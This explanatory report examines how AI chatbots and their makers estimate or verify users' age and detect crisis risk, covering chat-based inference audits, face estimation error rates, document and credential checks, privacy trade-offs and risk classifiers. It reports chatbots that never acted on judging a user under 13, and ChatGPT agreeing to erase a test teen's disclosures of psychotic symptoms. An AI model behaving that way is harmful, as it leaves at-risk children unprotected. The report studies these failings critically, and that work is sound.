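The test can't show which of these explanations is right or give an error rate for real teenagers. It does show that a week of heavy use and a plain statement of age were not enough. Geoffrey Fowler, who works at the institute that ran the test, argues in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (2026) that even seven days is a long time for a child to go without protections, and that OpenAI must either identify teenagers much faster or require stronger age checks before giving users access.

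A general weakness of inference is that it takes time. It needs conversations to analyse, whereas a date-of-birth box screens users before their first conversation. A child uses the adult version while the evidence builds up, and a child the system eventually identifies can open a new account with no history.

### What chatbots can tell from the conversation alone

In *Actions Speak Louder Than Chats*, Figueira, Chamarthi and colleagues (2026) tested how well five popular chatbots (ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity) could estimate a user's age from text. All five companies bar children under 13, except that Google lets them use Gemini with a parent's consent.

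The researchers wrote prompts for imaginary children aged 5, 7, 9 and 11. Some prompts stated the child's age or implied it by simple arithmetic ("I am in the 4th grade"). Others gave only indirect cues, such as a sum that a seven-year-old might learn at school or a question about a children's television programme. The researchers also wrote indirect prompts for teenagers and adults. A program typed the prompts into each chatbot's website and asked after each one how old the user seemed to be. At the end, it requested a poem about dogs to see whether the chatbot would still respond. The researchers ran 1,050 experiments, including repeats, between December 2025 and January 2026, each in a new chat.

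When a prompt stated the child's age, the chatbots correctly put the user under 13 in 93% of cases in single-prompt chats and 99% in longer ones. Indirect cues gave much poorer results, which depended heavily on the child's age:

| Age of the imaginary child | Placed under 13 after one indirect cue | Placed under 13 after six in the same chat |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 67% |
| 7 | 16% | 47% |
| 9 | 6% | 47% |
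| 11 | 3% | 7% |
| All | 19% | 42% |

The rise from 19% to 42% shows that extra cues help, but almost none of the improvement came from the 11-year-olds. After six cues, the percentage for each age is based on only 15 chats, so the 7% is a single chat. The youngest children may have been easy to spot because of their spelling. The researchers adjusted the writing to each age, so the five-year-old writes "i am in kindrgartin", while the 11-year-old uses full stops and capital letters. A real 11-year-old may write less neatly, and a real five-year-old may dictate to the chatbot or have a parent type.

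The audit's main limitation is that no child wrote any of the prompts. Figueira and colleagues based them on American school standards and media ratings because they knew of no collection of real conversations between children and chatbots. They put an age cue in every message, whereas a real child's chat might contain one cue in twenty messages, or a very obvious one that no researcher would think to invent. The 42% figure could therefore be too high or too low for real children.

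The percentages also combine wrong guesses with refusals to guess. Overall, the chatbots gave an estimate after only 46% of the children's indirect prompts, compared with 61% to 73% for teenagers and adults. Figueira and colleagues suspect "willful ignorance", meaning that companies may have designed their chatbots to avoid acknowledging children. They also point to Meta AI, which used childish slang and emojis from early on in the children's chats but kept estimating that they were adults.

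That is suggestive, but there are more innocent explanations. Most users are adults, so an adult age is a reasonable guess when there is little evidence, though a chatbot that always guessed 25 would mistake every child for an adult. Some of the errors look like simple mistakes. In one chat, ChatGPT correctly worked out that a user born in July 2020 was five, then changed the answer to 16 in the same reply on the grounds that it was now 2026.

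The finding about what chatbots did after estimating a user's age is much clearer. In 720 experiments with imaginary children, no chatbot blocked a user it had judged to be under 13. A chatbot suggested having a trusted adult around in only two of the experiments, and in neither did it mention parental consent.

The audit didn't test OpenAI's age prediction. Most of the experiments predate the January rollout, and the researchers used all five chatbots without logging in, so there was no account to score. A system that depends on account history likewise can't assess a child who uses a chatbot without an account.

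### When the label changes nothing

In both tests, chatbots produced the right age but the service did not act on it. In the terms Ma and colleagues use for age checks, there was evidence and a claim but no decision, so a better model of how children write would not have helped.

Figueira and colleagues built a prototype to show that acting on the estimate is technically easy. They instructed a Gemini model to keep estimating the user's age and to end the chat once it was confident that the user was under 13. It ended 59 of the 60 short chats in which the child's age was explicit. When there was only a single indirect cue, it ended six of 72 chats, all with the imaginary five-year-old. In longer chats, it ended every child's conversation before the researchers' fourth request for an age estimate, so it needed only a few indirect cues.

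This is a good result for a prototype that needed only written instructions, but it's weaker evidence that the method would be safe to use on everyone. The test covered only 66 chats with imaginary teenagers and adults. Even if the prototype had wrongly ended none of them, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 4% or 5%, which across a billion users would be tens of millions of people.

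A message saying "I am 13" does not always mean that the account's owner is 13. Novelists write it in dialogue, teachers put it in exercises, and a parent may briefly hand a child their phone. A proportionate response could be, for instance, to turn on the teen protections and ask the owner to confirm their age instead of closing the account. Doing nothing is hard to defend, because US regulators may conclude that a company knows a child's age once the child has stated it.

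It is harder for a determined teenager to fool an inference system than to lie in a self-declaration. In the earlier model of concealment, entering a false date of birth causes only a moment's discomfort. Fooling an inference system takes continuing effort, because a pupil who wants help with homework has to mention the homework. But the pupil can ask for homework help on one account and use another for everything else, or borrow an older sibling's account.

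### Inferring a psychiatric history from text

A service could use the same process as for age to infer a different label, such as "has attempted suicide" or "has had a psychotic episode", but almost every step is harder. Inferring the label from what people write may seem better than asking them, because about half of people with suicidal thoughts deny them in interviews.

To build and test a classifier (software that sorts accounts into groups), developers need example accounts whose correct group they already know. Identity documents can provide this for age. For crisis history, developers have three main sources, each with a serious gap. Medical records miss everyone who never told a doctor, and a chatbot company would need patients' permission to use them. Questionnaires miss people who conceal their history. Users' own statements in chats, such as "when I was in hospital after my attempt",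 are plentiful but come only from people willing to write them.

A classifier trained on people who disclose an attribute will be good at finding people who disclose it but may miss many who don't, and a test on the same kind of people won't reveal this. In an invented example, 100 users have a crisis history and 40 of them have mentioned it in a chat. The classifier finds 36 of those 40 but only 12 of the other 60. Its developers know about only the 40, so they would measure a sensitivity of 90%, when the true figure is 48%. They would also count the 12 correct finds as false alarms, because their records list those users as having no crisis history.

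People who conceal may also write differently. Someone who doesn't want a past suicide attempt on record can avoid the subject, say the question is for a friend, or use a different service. Their chats will then lack the words that reveal such a history in other people's. Indirect signs of risk can still exist when a person denies it. In Berman's study of patients who died by suicide, those who had denied suicidal thoughts had much the same recorded symptoms and circumstances as those who had reported them. But clinicians had recorded those signs after meeting the patients, and a user who asks a chatbot only for recipes and spreadsheet formulas reveals far less.

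A person's writing mostly reflects how they are now. Someone who had a psychotic episode nine years ago and has been well since may write exactly like anyone else. A divorce may lead a person with no psychiatric history to write like someone in crisis. So a classifier that seems to detect a history of crisis may largely be detecting present distress, which calls for a different response.

The subject of a conversation is also a poor guide to the user's own history. Nurses, psychology students, novelists and worried parents all write about psychosis. Since few users have had a psychotic episode, wrong flags could easily outnumber correct ones, as in the earlier PHQ-9 example, where only 10 in 1,000 users were depressed.

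Judging a published accuracy figure for such a classifier therefore requires knowing how its developers established who had the history, and how common the history was among the people they tested. If half the test group had it, a far larger share of the classifier's flags will be correct than among ordinary users. It also matters whether the developers tested the classifier on people from a different place, period or service than those it learned from. For example, many of the cues in the age audit, such as being in "the 2nd grade" or taking an Advanced Placement exam, would rarely come up with a British child. Similarly, a classifier trained on posts from a mental health forum, where people go to discuss their illness, may perform badly on chats about work and shopping.

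Finally, a user wrongly flagged as having had a psychotic episode has no good way to appeal. An adult mistaken for a minor can show a passport, but no document proves that a person has never had a psychotic episode. If the service accepts the user's denial, it is again relying on self-report, which it adopted inference to avoid.

In one of Common Sense Media's tests, a tester using an account registered to a 13-year-old described three days without sleep, hearing voices and receiving secret messages, then wrote that it had all been a joke and asked ChatGPT to forget it. ChatGPT replied that it had removed the disclosures from memory, though it also recommended talking to an adult. Common Sense Media objects that this erased signs of a possible crisis in a child. If a service that applies lasting labels accepts such retractions, anyone can clear their record by claiming to have been joking,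 but if it refuses them, people who really were joking, testing the chatbot or writing a story are left with a psychiatric label they can't remove.

### The privacy cost

Inference collects much more data than a question at sign-up, which collects one fact that the user knows about. To find the tenth of its users who are minors, a service also has to score the other nine-tenths, using what they talk about and when they are active. Every adult loses some privacy as a result, including those who are classified correctly and never notice the system.

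Opting out of OpenAI's age prediction can mean giving up some privacy. The company stops running it on an account once the owner verifies their age with a selfie or an identity document. According to OpenAI's help page, the settings menu doesn't show the verification option for accounts already identified as adult, so an adult whom the system has classed correctly may be unable to opt out this way. Anyone can still write to OpenAI to object to its use of their data for age prediction.

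OpenAI shows users in their settings whether their account counts as under or over 18, and emails anyone whom an updated prediction moves into the teen version. Users can therefore notice a mistake, but OpenAI doesn't tell them which signals produced it, so a misjudged adult can't correct the evidence and can only override the prediction with proof of age.

A company can also use a label for purposes other than the one it was made for. OpenAI says on its help page that it doesn't show ads on accounts it predicts to be under 18, so the prediction affects advertising as well as safety. This extra use protects children. But Common Sense Media found personalised advertising switched on by default when it created its teen accounts, and notes that such advertising can draw on users' chats and on what ChatGPT remembers about them. It also found no binding commitment in OpenAI's legal documents to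 keep ads away from teenagers. A company can change a policy stated only on a help page more easily than one it has promised in a contract.

The stakes are much higher with psychiatric history. A note on an account saying that its owner has probably had a psychotic episode is sensitive health information even if it's wrong, and a wrong note may do as much damage as a correct one if an employer, an insurer or an abusive partner sees it. The user may never have told anyone about their history, and may not know that the label exists, in which case they can't correct it. But telling them that they have been labelled as having a probable history of psychosis could be frightening, particularly if they have had a psychotic episode.

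A service that infers attributes can reduce these drawbacks by keeping only the resulting category and deleting the score, excluding health topics from the signals, barring other departments from using the label, and letting labels expire. Inferring age would still be workable under these limits, but excluding health topics would remove most of the evidence for psychiatric history.

Inference also brings back the problem of users misrepresenting themselves, which it was meant to solve. Once users learn that what they write can restrict their account, they have a reason to conceal things throughout their conversations, not just to lie on a form. A 15-year-old loses little by no longer mentioning school, but someone who stops mentioning a past suicide attempt may get worse answers when that history is relevant to their safety.

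## Verifying an attribute with documents, face scans or digital tokens

Verification relies on evidence that is harder to invent than a typed date of birth. A 15-year-old can stop mentioning school in chats, but can't easily change the birth date in a passport. But somebody has to examine the evidence, which is a drawback, so a designer needs to know who does this and what they learn from it.

### Matching a document to a face

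In a typical document check, the AI service pays another company to do the checking:

1. The service sends the user to the checking company.
2. The user photographs a passport, driving licence or identity card, and the company reads the date of birth.
3. The user takes a live selfie, and software compares it with the photo on the document, to show that the person holding the document is its owner.
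4. The company sends the service either the date of birth or just "over 18".

The company that checks the document sees the user's face, name and everything else on it, and knows which service sent the user. The service may learn only the user's age. The government that issued the document learns nothing if the company works from a photograph of it. Some companies instead read the chip in a modern document, which gives a stronger guarantee that the data are genuine.

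Lueks, Dreyer and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies*, rate document checks as highly reliable. They base this on the reliability of the documents themselves, not on a measured error rate.

### Estimating age from a face

Facial age estimation doesn't require a document. The user takes a selfie, software trained on faces of known age estimates how old they are, and the service compares the estimate with an age threshold. The software doesn't need to identify the user, and if it runs on their phone, the picture doesn't have to leave the device.

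The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests these programs on millions of official photographs. Its main measure is the average error, which is how many years the estimates are above or below the true age, on average. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024) gives results that NIST updated in August 2025. For 18- to 24-year-olds photographed in immigration offices, the average error ranged from 2.2 years for the best of 33 programs, made by Regula, to 5.9 years for the worst. Most programs did worse on webcam pictures from border crossings, where people often weren't facing the camera. A selfie taken in a dark bedroom may be harder still. NIST didn't test disguises or let people try again.

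Australia's government paid for the trial described in the Age Check Certification Scheme's *Age Assurance Technology Trial Part D* (2025). The best systems had an average error of 1.3 to 1.5 years, but when six providers' systems had to decide whether people were at least 16, with no safety margin, they accepted 73% of the 15-year-olds overall. If their errors had been equally likely in either direction, they would have accepted fewer than half, so they must have tended to overestimate this group's age. The trial excluded two other providers from this calculation because they consistently performed poorly.

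The trial's report is also inconsistent in places. The share of 16-year-olds wrongly refused is 8.5% in the text but 13.9% in the table. In *Age Assurance Technology Trial Final Report Released*, the digital rights group Electronic Frontiers Australia objects to describing the technology as "private, efficient and effective", citing its significant gaps and margins of error.

### Why a limit of 18 needs a higher pass mark

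Suppose a program's average error is 2.5 years, its errors follow a bell curve, and it overestimates as often as it underestimates. The standard deviation is then about 3.1 years. If the service accepts everyone whose estimated age is 18 or more, a person who has just turned 17 needs an overestimate of only one year to get in. A higher pass mark makes this less likely, but it also stops more adults, who then have to prove their age in another way:

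| Pass mark | 17-year-olds who get in | 20-year-olds who need a document | 30-year-olds who need a document |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 37% | 26% | almost none |
| 21 | 10% | 63% | 0.2% |
| 25 | 0.5% | 94% | 6% |

With a pass mark of 25, face estimation spares most 30-year-olds from showing a document but helps hardly any 20-year-olds.

Real programs let in more minors than the bell curve predicts. Hanaoka and colleagues found that Regula's program estimated 2.4% of 17-year-olds to be 25 or older, even though its average error is smaller than in the example. The worst program did this for 52% of them. Raising the pass mark from 25 to 28 cut Regula's figure to 0.5%.

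The Age Check Certification Scheme suggests a lower margin. In its example for an age limit of 18, a service accepts people estimated to be 21 or older, refuses those estimated to be under 15, and asks everyone in between for more evidence. The scheme says the rate of wrongly accepted minors approaches zero when the threshold is 21 or 22. That looks too optimistic for 17-year-olds, since some of them are accepted even when the threshold is 25.

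The lowest rate in NIST's May 2026 update was 1.7%, plus or minus one percentage point, at a pass mark of 25, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*. The article doesn't give the ages of the minors covered, so it isn't clear how much of an improvement this is.

The share of adults who need a document depends on their ages. Hanaoka and colleagues calculated that, with a pass mark of 25, Regula's program would send 12.6% of adults for another check if their ages were spread evenly from 18 to 71. This is close to the 13% it would send if it stopped everyone aged 18 to 24 and nobody older (seven of the 54 ages in that range). If a chatbot's adult users were spread evenly from 18 to 40, the same reasoning gives a share of 30% (seven of 23 ages).

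### ChatGPT's check

ChatGPT uses a company called Persona to check the ages of adults who want to leave the teen version. According to OpenAI's help page, Persona may ask for a live selfie, a government identity document or, in some countries such as Italy, both. The photo of the document must show the user's full name, date of birth and face, but users can cover the document number.

Persona deletes the selfie or document within seven days of the check. OpenAI never receives either image, but it receives and stores a date of birth or an age prediction.

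The arrangement keeps the most sensitive information apart, because Persona has the user's face and possibly their name, while OpenAI has their conversations. OpenAI may still receive the user's exact date of birth, when it only needs to know whether they are over 18. The help page doesn't list the threshold for passing the selfie check, so a 20-year-old can't tell in advance whether a selfie will be enough.

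Users also depend on a contractor they didn't choose. In October 2025 OpenAI used Yoti, and verification data was supposed to be deleted immediately, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *AI Chatbots’ Coming Age-Verification Headache* (2025). A year later OpenAI uses Persona, and the limit for deleting the data is seven days.

OpenAI stops running age prediction on an account once its owner has proved their age. This removes a safeguard against an adult passing the check and then letting a child use the account. Lueks and colleagues point out that only continuing to infer the user's age might reveal the change of user.

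### Confirmation by a bank or phone company

Banks and phone companies often already know their customers' ages, so they can confirm a customer's age without another document check. The user chooses their bank, logs in as usual and lets the bank tell the AI service that they are over 18, so they don't have to give a copy of their passport to another company.

However, the bank learns that its customer is using the service. Lueks and colleagues argue that this is very difficult or impossible to avoid when the check happens at the moment of access, so they advise against such arrangements. The name of a mental health chatbot would reveal much more about the customer than the name of a general one. The bank may also send the service more information than it needs, such as the customer's name or full date of birth.

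A phone company that checks a user's age can give a correct answer about the wrong person. If a parent pays for a teenager's phone, the company may have only the parent's age on record.

### An age signal from the device or app store

A phone or computer can also establish its owner's age once, store the result and send it to every service that requests it. The AI service receives an age range. If the device does the whole check itself, no outside company needs to see a document or a selfie. Lueks and colleagues rank this second, after parental controls, partly because services can adopt it easily.

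The service has to trust whatever signal the device sends, which may not be based on any evidence. California will require operating system makers to provide age-range signals by 2027, according to Ma and colleagues. Lueks and colleagues describe the measure as requiring those companies to collect age data from the user at registration. If the user just types a date of birth, the check still relies on self-report, and a false answer now reaches every app on the device.

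An age entered when setting up a phone may be more accurate than one entered into a chatbot, because a parent who sets up a child's phone has less reason than the child to enter a false age. This advantage disappears if the child sets up the phone alone or uses a computer registered to an adult.

### A digital credential that reveals only "over 18"

A digital credential is a signed electronic record that the user keeps on their own device. With a zero-knowledge proof, the user can show that the record says they are over 18 without showing the record itself:

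1. An issuer, such as a government office or a bank, checks the user's age once. It creates a record containing the date of birth and adds a digital signature that nobody else can forge.
2. The user's phone stores the signed record in an app called a wallet.
3. An AI service asks for proof that the user is over 18.
4. The wallet calculates a proof of two things: that it holds a record with a valid signature from the issuer, and that the date of birth in it is at least 18 years ago.
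5. The service checks the proof using a key that the issuer has published. It never sees the date of birth or the signature.

To protect privacy fully, a proof of age must tell the service only that the user is old enough. The issuer must also be unable to find out where the user showed the proof, and services must be unable to use the proofs to recognise the same person again. Lueks and colleagues report that the European Union's digital identity framework requires all three.

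Cryptographers worked out systems of this kind in the early 2000s, but deployment has been slow. Lueks and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that services still had significant work to do before they could accept such proofs, and that developers still had to build wallets that supported them. Recent proposals use a simpler method, in which the issuer gives each user a batch of single-use tokens, like numbered vouchers. Services can't link one token to another, but if a service passes a token's number to the issuer, the issuer can work out who used it.

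Google proposed another method in 2025, which creates the proof directly from the digital information in a modern passport or identity card, so nobody has to issue a separate credential. It relies on very recent cryptography that other researchers had not yet verified. OpenAI's help page does not list any of these methods among the options for ChatGPT's check.

| Method | What the AI service learns | Who else sees the evidence | Who else learns that the user is visiting the service |
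|---|---|---|---|
| Document and selfie | Age or date of birth | The checking company | The checking company |
| Face estimation | Estimated age, or pass or fail | The checking company, or nobody if the phone does it | The checking company, if there is one |
| Bank or phone company | Age, sometimes name | Nobody new | The bank or phone company |
| Device signal | Age range | Nobody new, if the device does the check | Nobody new |
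| Zero-knowledge credential | That the user is over 18 | The issuer, once | Nobody |

### Leaked identity documents

In October 2025 the chat platform Discord announced a breach involving a customer service contractor that may have exposed photos of about 70,000 users' government identity documents. The contractor had used the photos to review appeals about users' ages, so the people affected included users trying to correct a mistake. Lueks and colleagues also cite a report by the security news site Cybernews of a large leak of identity data, though they don't connect it with age checks.

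Deleting images quickly limits how much a thief can take. The number of people whose images a company holds is roughly the number it checks each day times the number of days it keeps the images. A company that checks 10,000 people a day and deletes everything after seven days holds images of about 70,000 people at any time. If it kept them for a year, it would hold images of 3.65 million. Even a seven-day limit can leave as many people exposed as the Discord breach did. Users also can't easily confirm that a company has deleted anything.

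The NYU Stern Center worries more about smaller AI companies than about OpenAI, which is under close scrutiny. It argues that the smaller companies may be tempted to use age-check data for advertising, and notes that Character.AI, a companion chatbot company, reserves the right to share user data with advertising partners. The center gives no example of a company using identity documents this way.

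A zero-knowledge credential reduces the risk considerably, because an AI service that receives only "over 18" has no documents to lose. The issuer still has to check the user's age, but a government or bank often already has that information.

### People without documents

Lueks and colleagues cite estimates that 11% of US adults and 60% of 15- to 19-year-olds have no driving licence or similar photo identification. The second figure includes many people under 18, but it suggests that many 18- and 19-year-olds lack a document too. Face estimation with a safety margin sends nearly everyone of that age to the document check. Migrants, homeless people and international visitors may also have trouble producing the required document.

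Credentials are little help to them, because an issuer usually needs a document or an existing customer relationship to confirm someone's age. An issuer could instead rely on an age estimate from a face scan, which Lueks and colleagues consider acceptable. The Age Check Certification Scheme disagrees, because an estimate lacks the certainty that a lasting credential should have. If the estimate wrongly classed a minor as an adult, the credential would let them into every service that accepts it.

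Some people have documents but don't want to use them. In a US survey cited by Lueks and colleagues, two-thirds of respondents were uncomfortable uploading government identification to social media companies. Yet in an Australian survey, two-thirds were comfortable showing an official identity card to prove their age online, compared with 38% for a face scan or voice recording. The results may differ because only the American question named social media companies as the recipients. People may also behave differently when they face a check. An adult who refuses one on ChatGPT can still use the teen version.

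### Unequal errors

Face estimation doesn't protect or inconvenience everyone equally. Hanaoka and colleagues compared 17-year-olds by sex and region of birth, which they used as a rough substitute for ethnicity. These are the percentages that three programs estimated to be 25 or older:

| Program | Girls born in East Africa | Girls born in Eastern Europe | Boys born in East Africa | Boys born in Eastern Europe |
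|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regula | 7% | 2% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Innovatrics (001) | 17% | 2% | 2% | 0% |
| Yoti (003) | 11% | 5% | 1.2% | 0.6% |

Of these four groups, girls born in East Africa got past each of the three programs most often, so a gate using any of these programs would protect those girls least. Yoti's program let in girls born in East Asia about as often (12%). In groups whose ages a program tends to underestimate, more adults have to show documents. A good overall average can hide both problems.

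The Australian trial reported no significant evidence of systematic differences in error rates between skin tones. But the Guardian's analysis of the trial's data found that the software was less accurate for people with Indigenous or south-east Asian backgrounds, according to Biometric Update's *Age assurance trial’s statement on bias called into question in data analysis*. The two findings don't strictly contradict each other, because people with the same skin tone can have different backgrounds. According to the trial's own report, Indigenous people are underrepresented in the data used to train the software.

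The differences are shrinking among newer programs, according to Biometric Update. A credential based on a birth record avoids them altogether, but only for people who can get one.

When a check wrongly refuses someone, it may be unclear who should correct the error, because different companies may supply the evidence, evaluate it and decide what the user can do. Of the 85 publications that Ma and colleagues reviewed, only 25 discussed accuracy, error or fairness. The literature as a whole rarely identified who was responsible for a wrongful exclusion or how a user could challenge it.

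### The loss of anonymity

A service that lets people chat without an account would have to check their age at every visit or find a way to recognise them when they return. Lueks and colleagues expect this to push services towards requiring accounts and tracking visitors more closely. Adults who used to ask a chatbot about an illness or an abusive partner without logging in would then leave a record linked to an account, even if the age check revealed nothing else about them.

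The greatest advantage of credentials is that a user can prove their age at each visit without revealing who they are or that they have visited before. This works only if the credential has all the privacy protections described earlier. Lueks and colleagues also warn that the same technology could prove nationality or immigration status, and nothing technical would stop a service or government from demanding such proof.

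### Why crisis history has no equivalent

A passport can prove someone's age, but no document can prove that someone has never had a crisis such as a suicide attempt or a psychotic episode, which restricting access based on crisis history would require.

There is good evidence that medical records would miss many people with suicidal thoughts or behaviour. Hallford and colleagues estimated that fewer than half of such people tell anyone. If so, the share who tell a doctor, and whose doctor records it, must be even lower. The Swedish review of people who died by suicide also found such thoughts or behaviour in only a minority of their recent records.

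Suppose 100 of a service's 1,000 users have a crisis history, and medical records mention it for 40 of them (invented figures). If the service required every user's records, it would find nothing relevant for 960 users, 60 of whom have a crisis history. If it asked users instead, and half of the 100 answered truthfully, it would identify 50 people, ten more than through records, and nobody would have to hand over their medical history.

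Psychiatric hospitalisation is a partial exception, because a hospital stay does leave a record. In the United States, background checks on gun buyers search for court-ordered psychiatric commitments. But these checks don't cover voluntary admissions and aren't available to chatbot companies.

A doctor could examine each user and certify them as safe, much as medical examiners do for pilots. The certification would still depend partly on what the user told the doctor, and many pilots are reluctant to disclose psychological symptoms to their doctors. Examining every chatbot user would also be impractical, and the certificate could be out of date a week later.

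Better cryptography wouldn't solve this. In principle, a health authority could issue a credential for "no recorded psychotic episode", and a zero-knowledge proof could keep the rest of the record private. But the credential would miss episodes that nobody recorded, and the proof wouldn't protect the privacy of the people the gate restricts. If a service restricted only people who couldn't prove they had no psychiatric history, the restriction would suggest that they had one. Failing to prove you are over 18 carries little shame by comparison, since you may be a minor or an adult without a passport. This argument rests on how such a gate would work, since nobody appears to have built one.

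Requiring proof might also deter people from seeking care, since a visit to a psychiatrist could later lead to losing access to tools they use for work or study. The evidence for this is indirect. Pilots, and the former psychiatric inpatients in Podlogar and colleagues' study, were reluctant to tell others about their condition, but that doesn't show that people would avoid treatment to keep access to a chatbot. The possible harm is still serious enough for a designer to take into account.

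Verifying a diagnosis is much more practical when it grants access than when it bars access. Someone who wants an AI therapy device for depression has a reason to show a doctor's diagnosis, and the document only has to prove that the diagnosis exists. The FDA's advisers could therefore reasonably ask for confirmation of a depressive disorder, but a service that wants to exclude people with a crisis history has no comparable document to request.

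## Watching for signs of risk during use

A service can monitor conversations for signs that a user is at risk now, and act when those signs appear. Monitoring lets it respond to a crisis without knowing or verifying the user's history, and users don't have to disclose anything before they start.

Monitoring can catch a crisis that begins after sign-up, as with the 39 Sona users whose first alert came later in the month. It can also detect signs that users don't recognise in themselves, because people who believe their delusions may describe them to a chatbot in detail.

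Monitoring also allows the response to end when the danger passes. It would not restrict people who have long been well, whereas a rule based on crisis history would keep restricting them.

### From a message to an alert

OpenAI has described its process most fully for Trusted Contact, an optional feature that lets an adult choose someone to receive a message if they seem to be in danger. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), it works like this:

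1. The user names one adult, who has a week to accept the role.
2. Software scans the user's conversations. If it detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify the contact. It also suggests ways for the user to start a conversation with that person.
3. A small team of trained staff reviews the situation. OpenAI aims to do this in under an hour.
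4. If the reviewers also see a serious concern, the contact receives a short message. It says that self-harm came up in a worrying way and encourages them to check in, but includes nothing from the chat itself.

A similar system for teenagers alerts a parent who has linked an account to theirs. OpenAI introduced these alerts in September 2025. In July 2026 it said it would also tell parents when a linked teenager broke its rules on violence (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI will start notifying parents if their teen has been kicked off*). In August it added alerts about eating disorders.

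In September 2025, OpenAI said it would try to contact the parents of a suicidal user under 18 and, if it couldn't reach them and harm was imminent, would contact the authorities. 404 Media's *ChatGPT Will Guess Your Age and Might Require ID for Age Verification* quotes the announcement.

Other responses involve nobody outside the conversation. ChatGPT can show a helpline number, or a different model can write the reply. In September 2025 OpenAI began sending some conversations with signs of acute distress to a reasoning model, which the company said applied safety guidelines more consistently, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025).

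Each response needs its own threshold. The formula from age prediction, *F* / (*F* + *M*), also applies here, where *F* is the harm of acting needlessly and *M* is the harm of failing to act in a crisis. Showing someone a helpline number they don't need does very little harm. If *M* is 99 times *F*, the service should show the number whenever the probability of a crisis is above 1%. A needless message to a parent can do much more harm, and if *M* is only three times *F*, the threshold rises to 25%.

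A message can also look harmless on its own when the warning signs came earlier, perhaps in another conversation. OpenAI therefore has a model write "safety summaries", short notes about earlier signs of risk. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) says the company keeps these notes for a limited time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern.

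### A million people a week

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (27 October 2025) estimated that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent". ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users at the time, according to ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly*, so that is about 1.2 million people. OpenAI also estimated that 0.07% of weekly users, or about 560,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Some people are in both groups.

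These estimates are based on what people write. Some of the 1.2 million may not be in danger, and the figure leaves out suicidal people who use ChatGPT without mentioning suicidal thoughts. OpenAI warns that its estimates may change substantially as its methods improve. ChatGPT has since passed a billion weekly users, but the 2025 percentage may not apply to them, because the users or the chatbot's effect on them may have changed.

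OpenAI's automated test scored ChatGPT's replies as 91% compliant with the company's desired behaviour in more than 1,000 conversations about suicide and self-harm, which OpenAI had chosen for their difficulty. OpenAI says error rates on such tests don't represent ordinary use. ABC7 News misreports the result as an admission by OpenAI that ChatGPT fails to direct people to professional help 9% of the time.

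Because so few conversations contain signs of suicidal planning, even a very accurate classifier will mostly flag people who aren't at risk. Suppose that 150 of 100,000 users are at risk. A classifier with a sensitivity of 94% and a specificity of 99% then passes its flags to human reviewers, who confirm 90% of the real cases and wrongly confirm 5% of the others (all invented figures, except that 150 matches OpenAI's rate):

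| | At risk and flagged | Not at risk but flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the classifier | 141 | About 1,000 | 12% |
| After human review | 127 | 50 | 72% |

Human review removes most of the false alarms but also dismisses 14 real cases. The true benefit would be smaller, because reviewers read the same words as the classifier and some messages will mislead both.

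Review also takes a lot of staff. At ten minutes per case, reviewing 1.2 million people's conversations in a week would take 5,000 reviewers working 40 hours each. OpenAI's "small team" must see only a small fraction of them. This may be because most users have no trusted contact or linked parent to notify, or because the threshold for review is much higher than the one behind the 0.15% figure.

### How well the software detects a crisis

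Areias, Botelho and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support*, tested a system that reads each message together with everything before it. A quick classifier flags possible risk, then a slower reasoning model checks whether the danger is real or whether the user is, for example, exaggerating or describing the past. Most of the researchers work at Sword Health, which built the system.

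The researchers had one language model play patients, using profiles based on real posts about mental health, while another replied. Five psychologists then marked where a risk of self-harm or harm to others first appeared. The system flagged 92% of the conversations in which at least one psychologist had seen a risk, and wrongly flagged 15% of the others.

Some of the correct flags came late. Among the 264 risky conversations, the system's first flag came at the same message as the psychologists' in 55%, one message later in 14%, and at least two messages later in 21%. It came early in 2%, and the system missed the risk in 8%. Part of the delay is a matter of judgement, since when more than one psychologist saw a risk in a conversation, they placed its start at the same message only 61% of the time.

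All the false alarms were about harm to others rather than self-harm. When the researchers applied a stricter standard, counting a conversation as risky only if a majority of the psychologists agreed, 55% of the flags for harm to others were correct, down from 84%.

Two-thirds of the test conversations contained a risk, far more than in ordinary use. If 1% did, the same accuracy would produce 92 correct flags and 1,485 false ones per 10,000 conversations, so only 6% of flags would be correct.

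Real conversations are much harder to collect, but companies that run chatbots have them. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) examined 20,000 conversations with Ash, a mental health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, where several of the researchers work. They used a language model to search the conversations afterwards for suicidal thoughts and self-injury. To test the model, clinicians read a random sample of 600 conversations without knowing which ones it had flagged. They found six that mentioned such thoughts or behaviour. The model had flagged all six, along with five others.

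That is a specificity of 99.2%, much better than in the simulated conversations, but barely half of the flags were correct. The sensitivity of 100% is based on only six cases, so the true value could be as low as 54%.

Ash has a separate safety classifier. The judge flagged 800 of the 20,000 conversations, and the classifier had already flagged 456 of those. Clinicians reviewed the other 344 and found 80 real cases that the classifier had missed. Even if all 456 were real, the classifier caught only 85% of the known cases.

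The chatbot itself had given crisis resources in 77 of the 80 cases, because it can respond to what a user writes even when the classifier doesn't flag it. But if alerts to another person had depended on the classifier, none would have been sent in any of the 80 cases.

People with mental health problems who are not suicidal may be the most likely to be flagged by mistake. *Reliable Self-Harm Risk Screening via Adaptive Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) tested language models on single posts from Reddit forums. The models missed 5 of 50 posts from a forum about suicide, but flagged about 23% of the posts labelled safe, which included posts from forums on depression, anxiety and bipolar disorder. The labels were based on each forum's subject, so some of the "safe" posts may have contained a real risk.

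| Evaluation | Material | Risky items flagged | Safe items wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Areias and colleagues | 400 simulated conversations | 92% | 15% |
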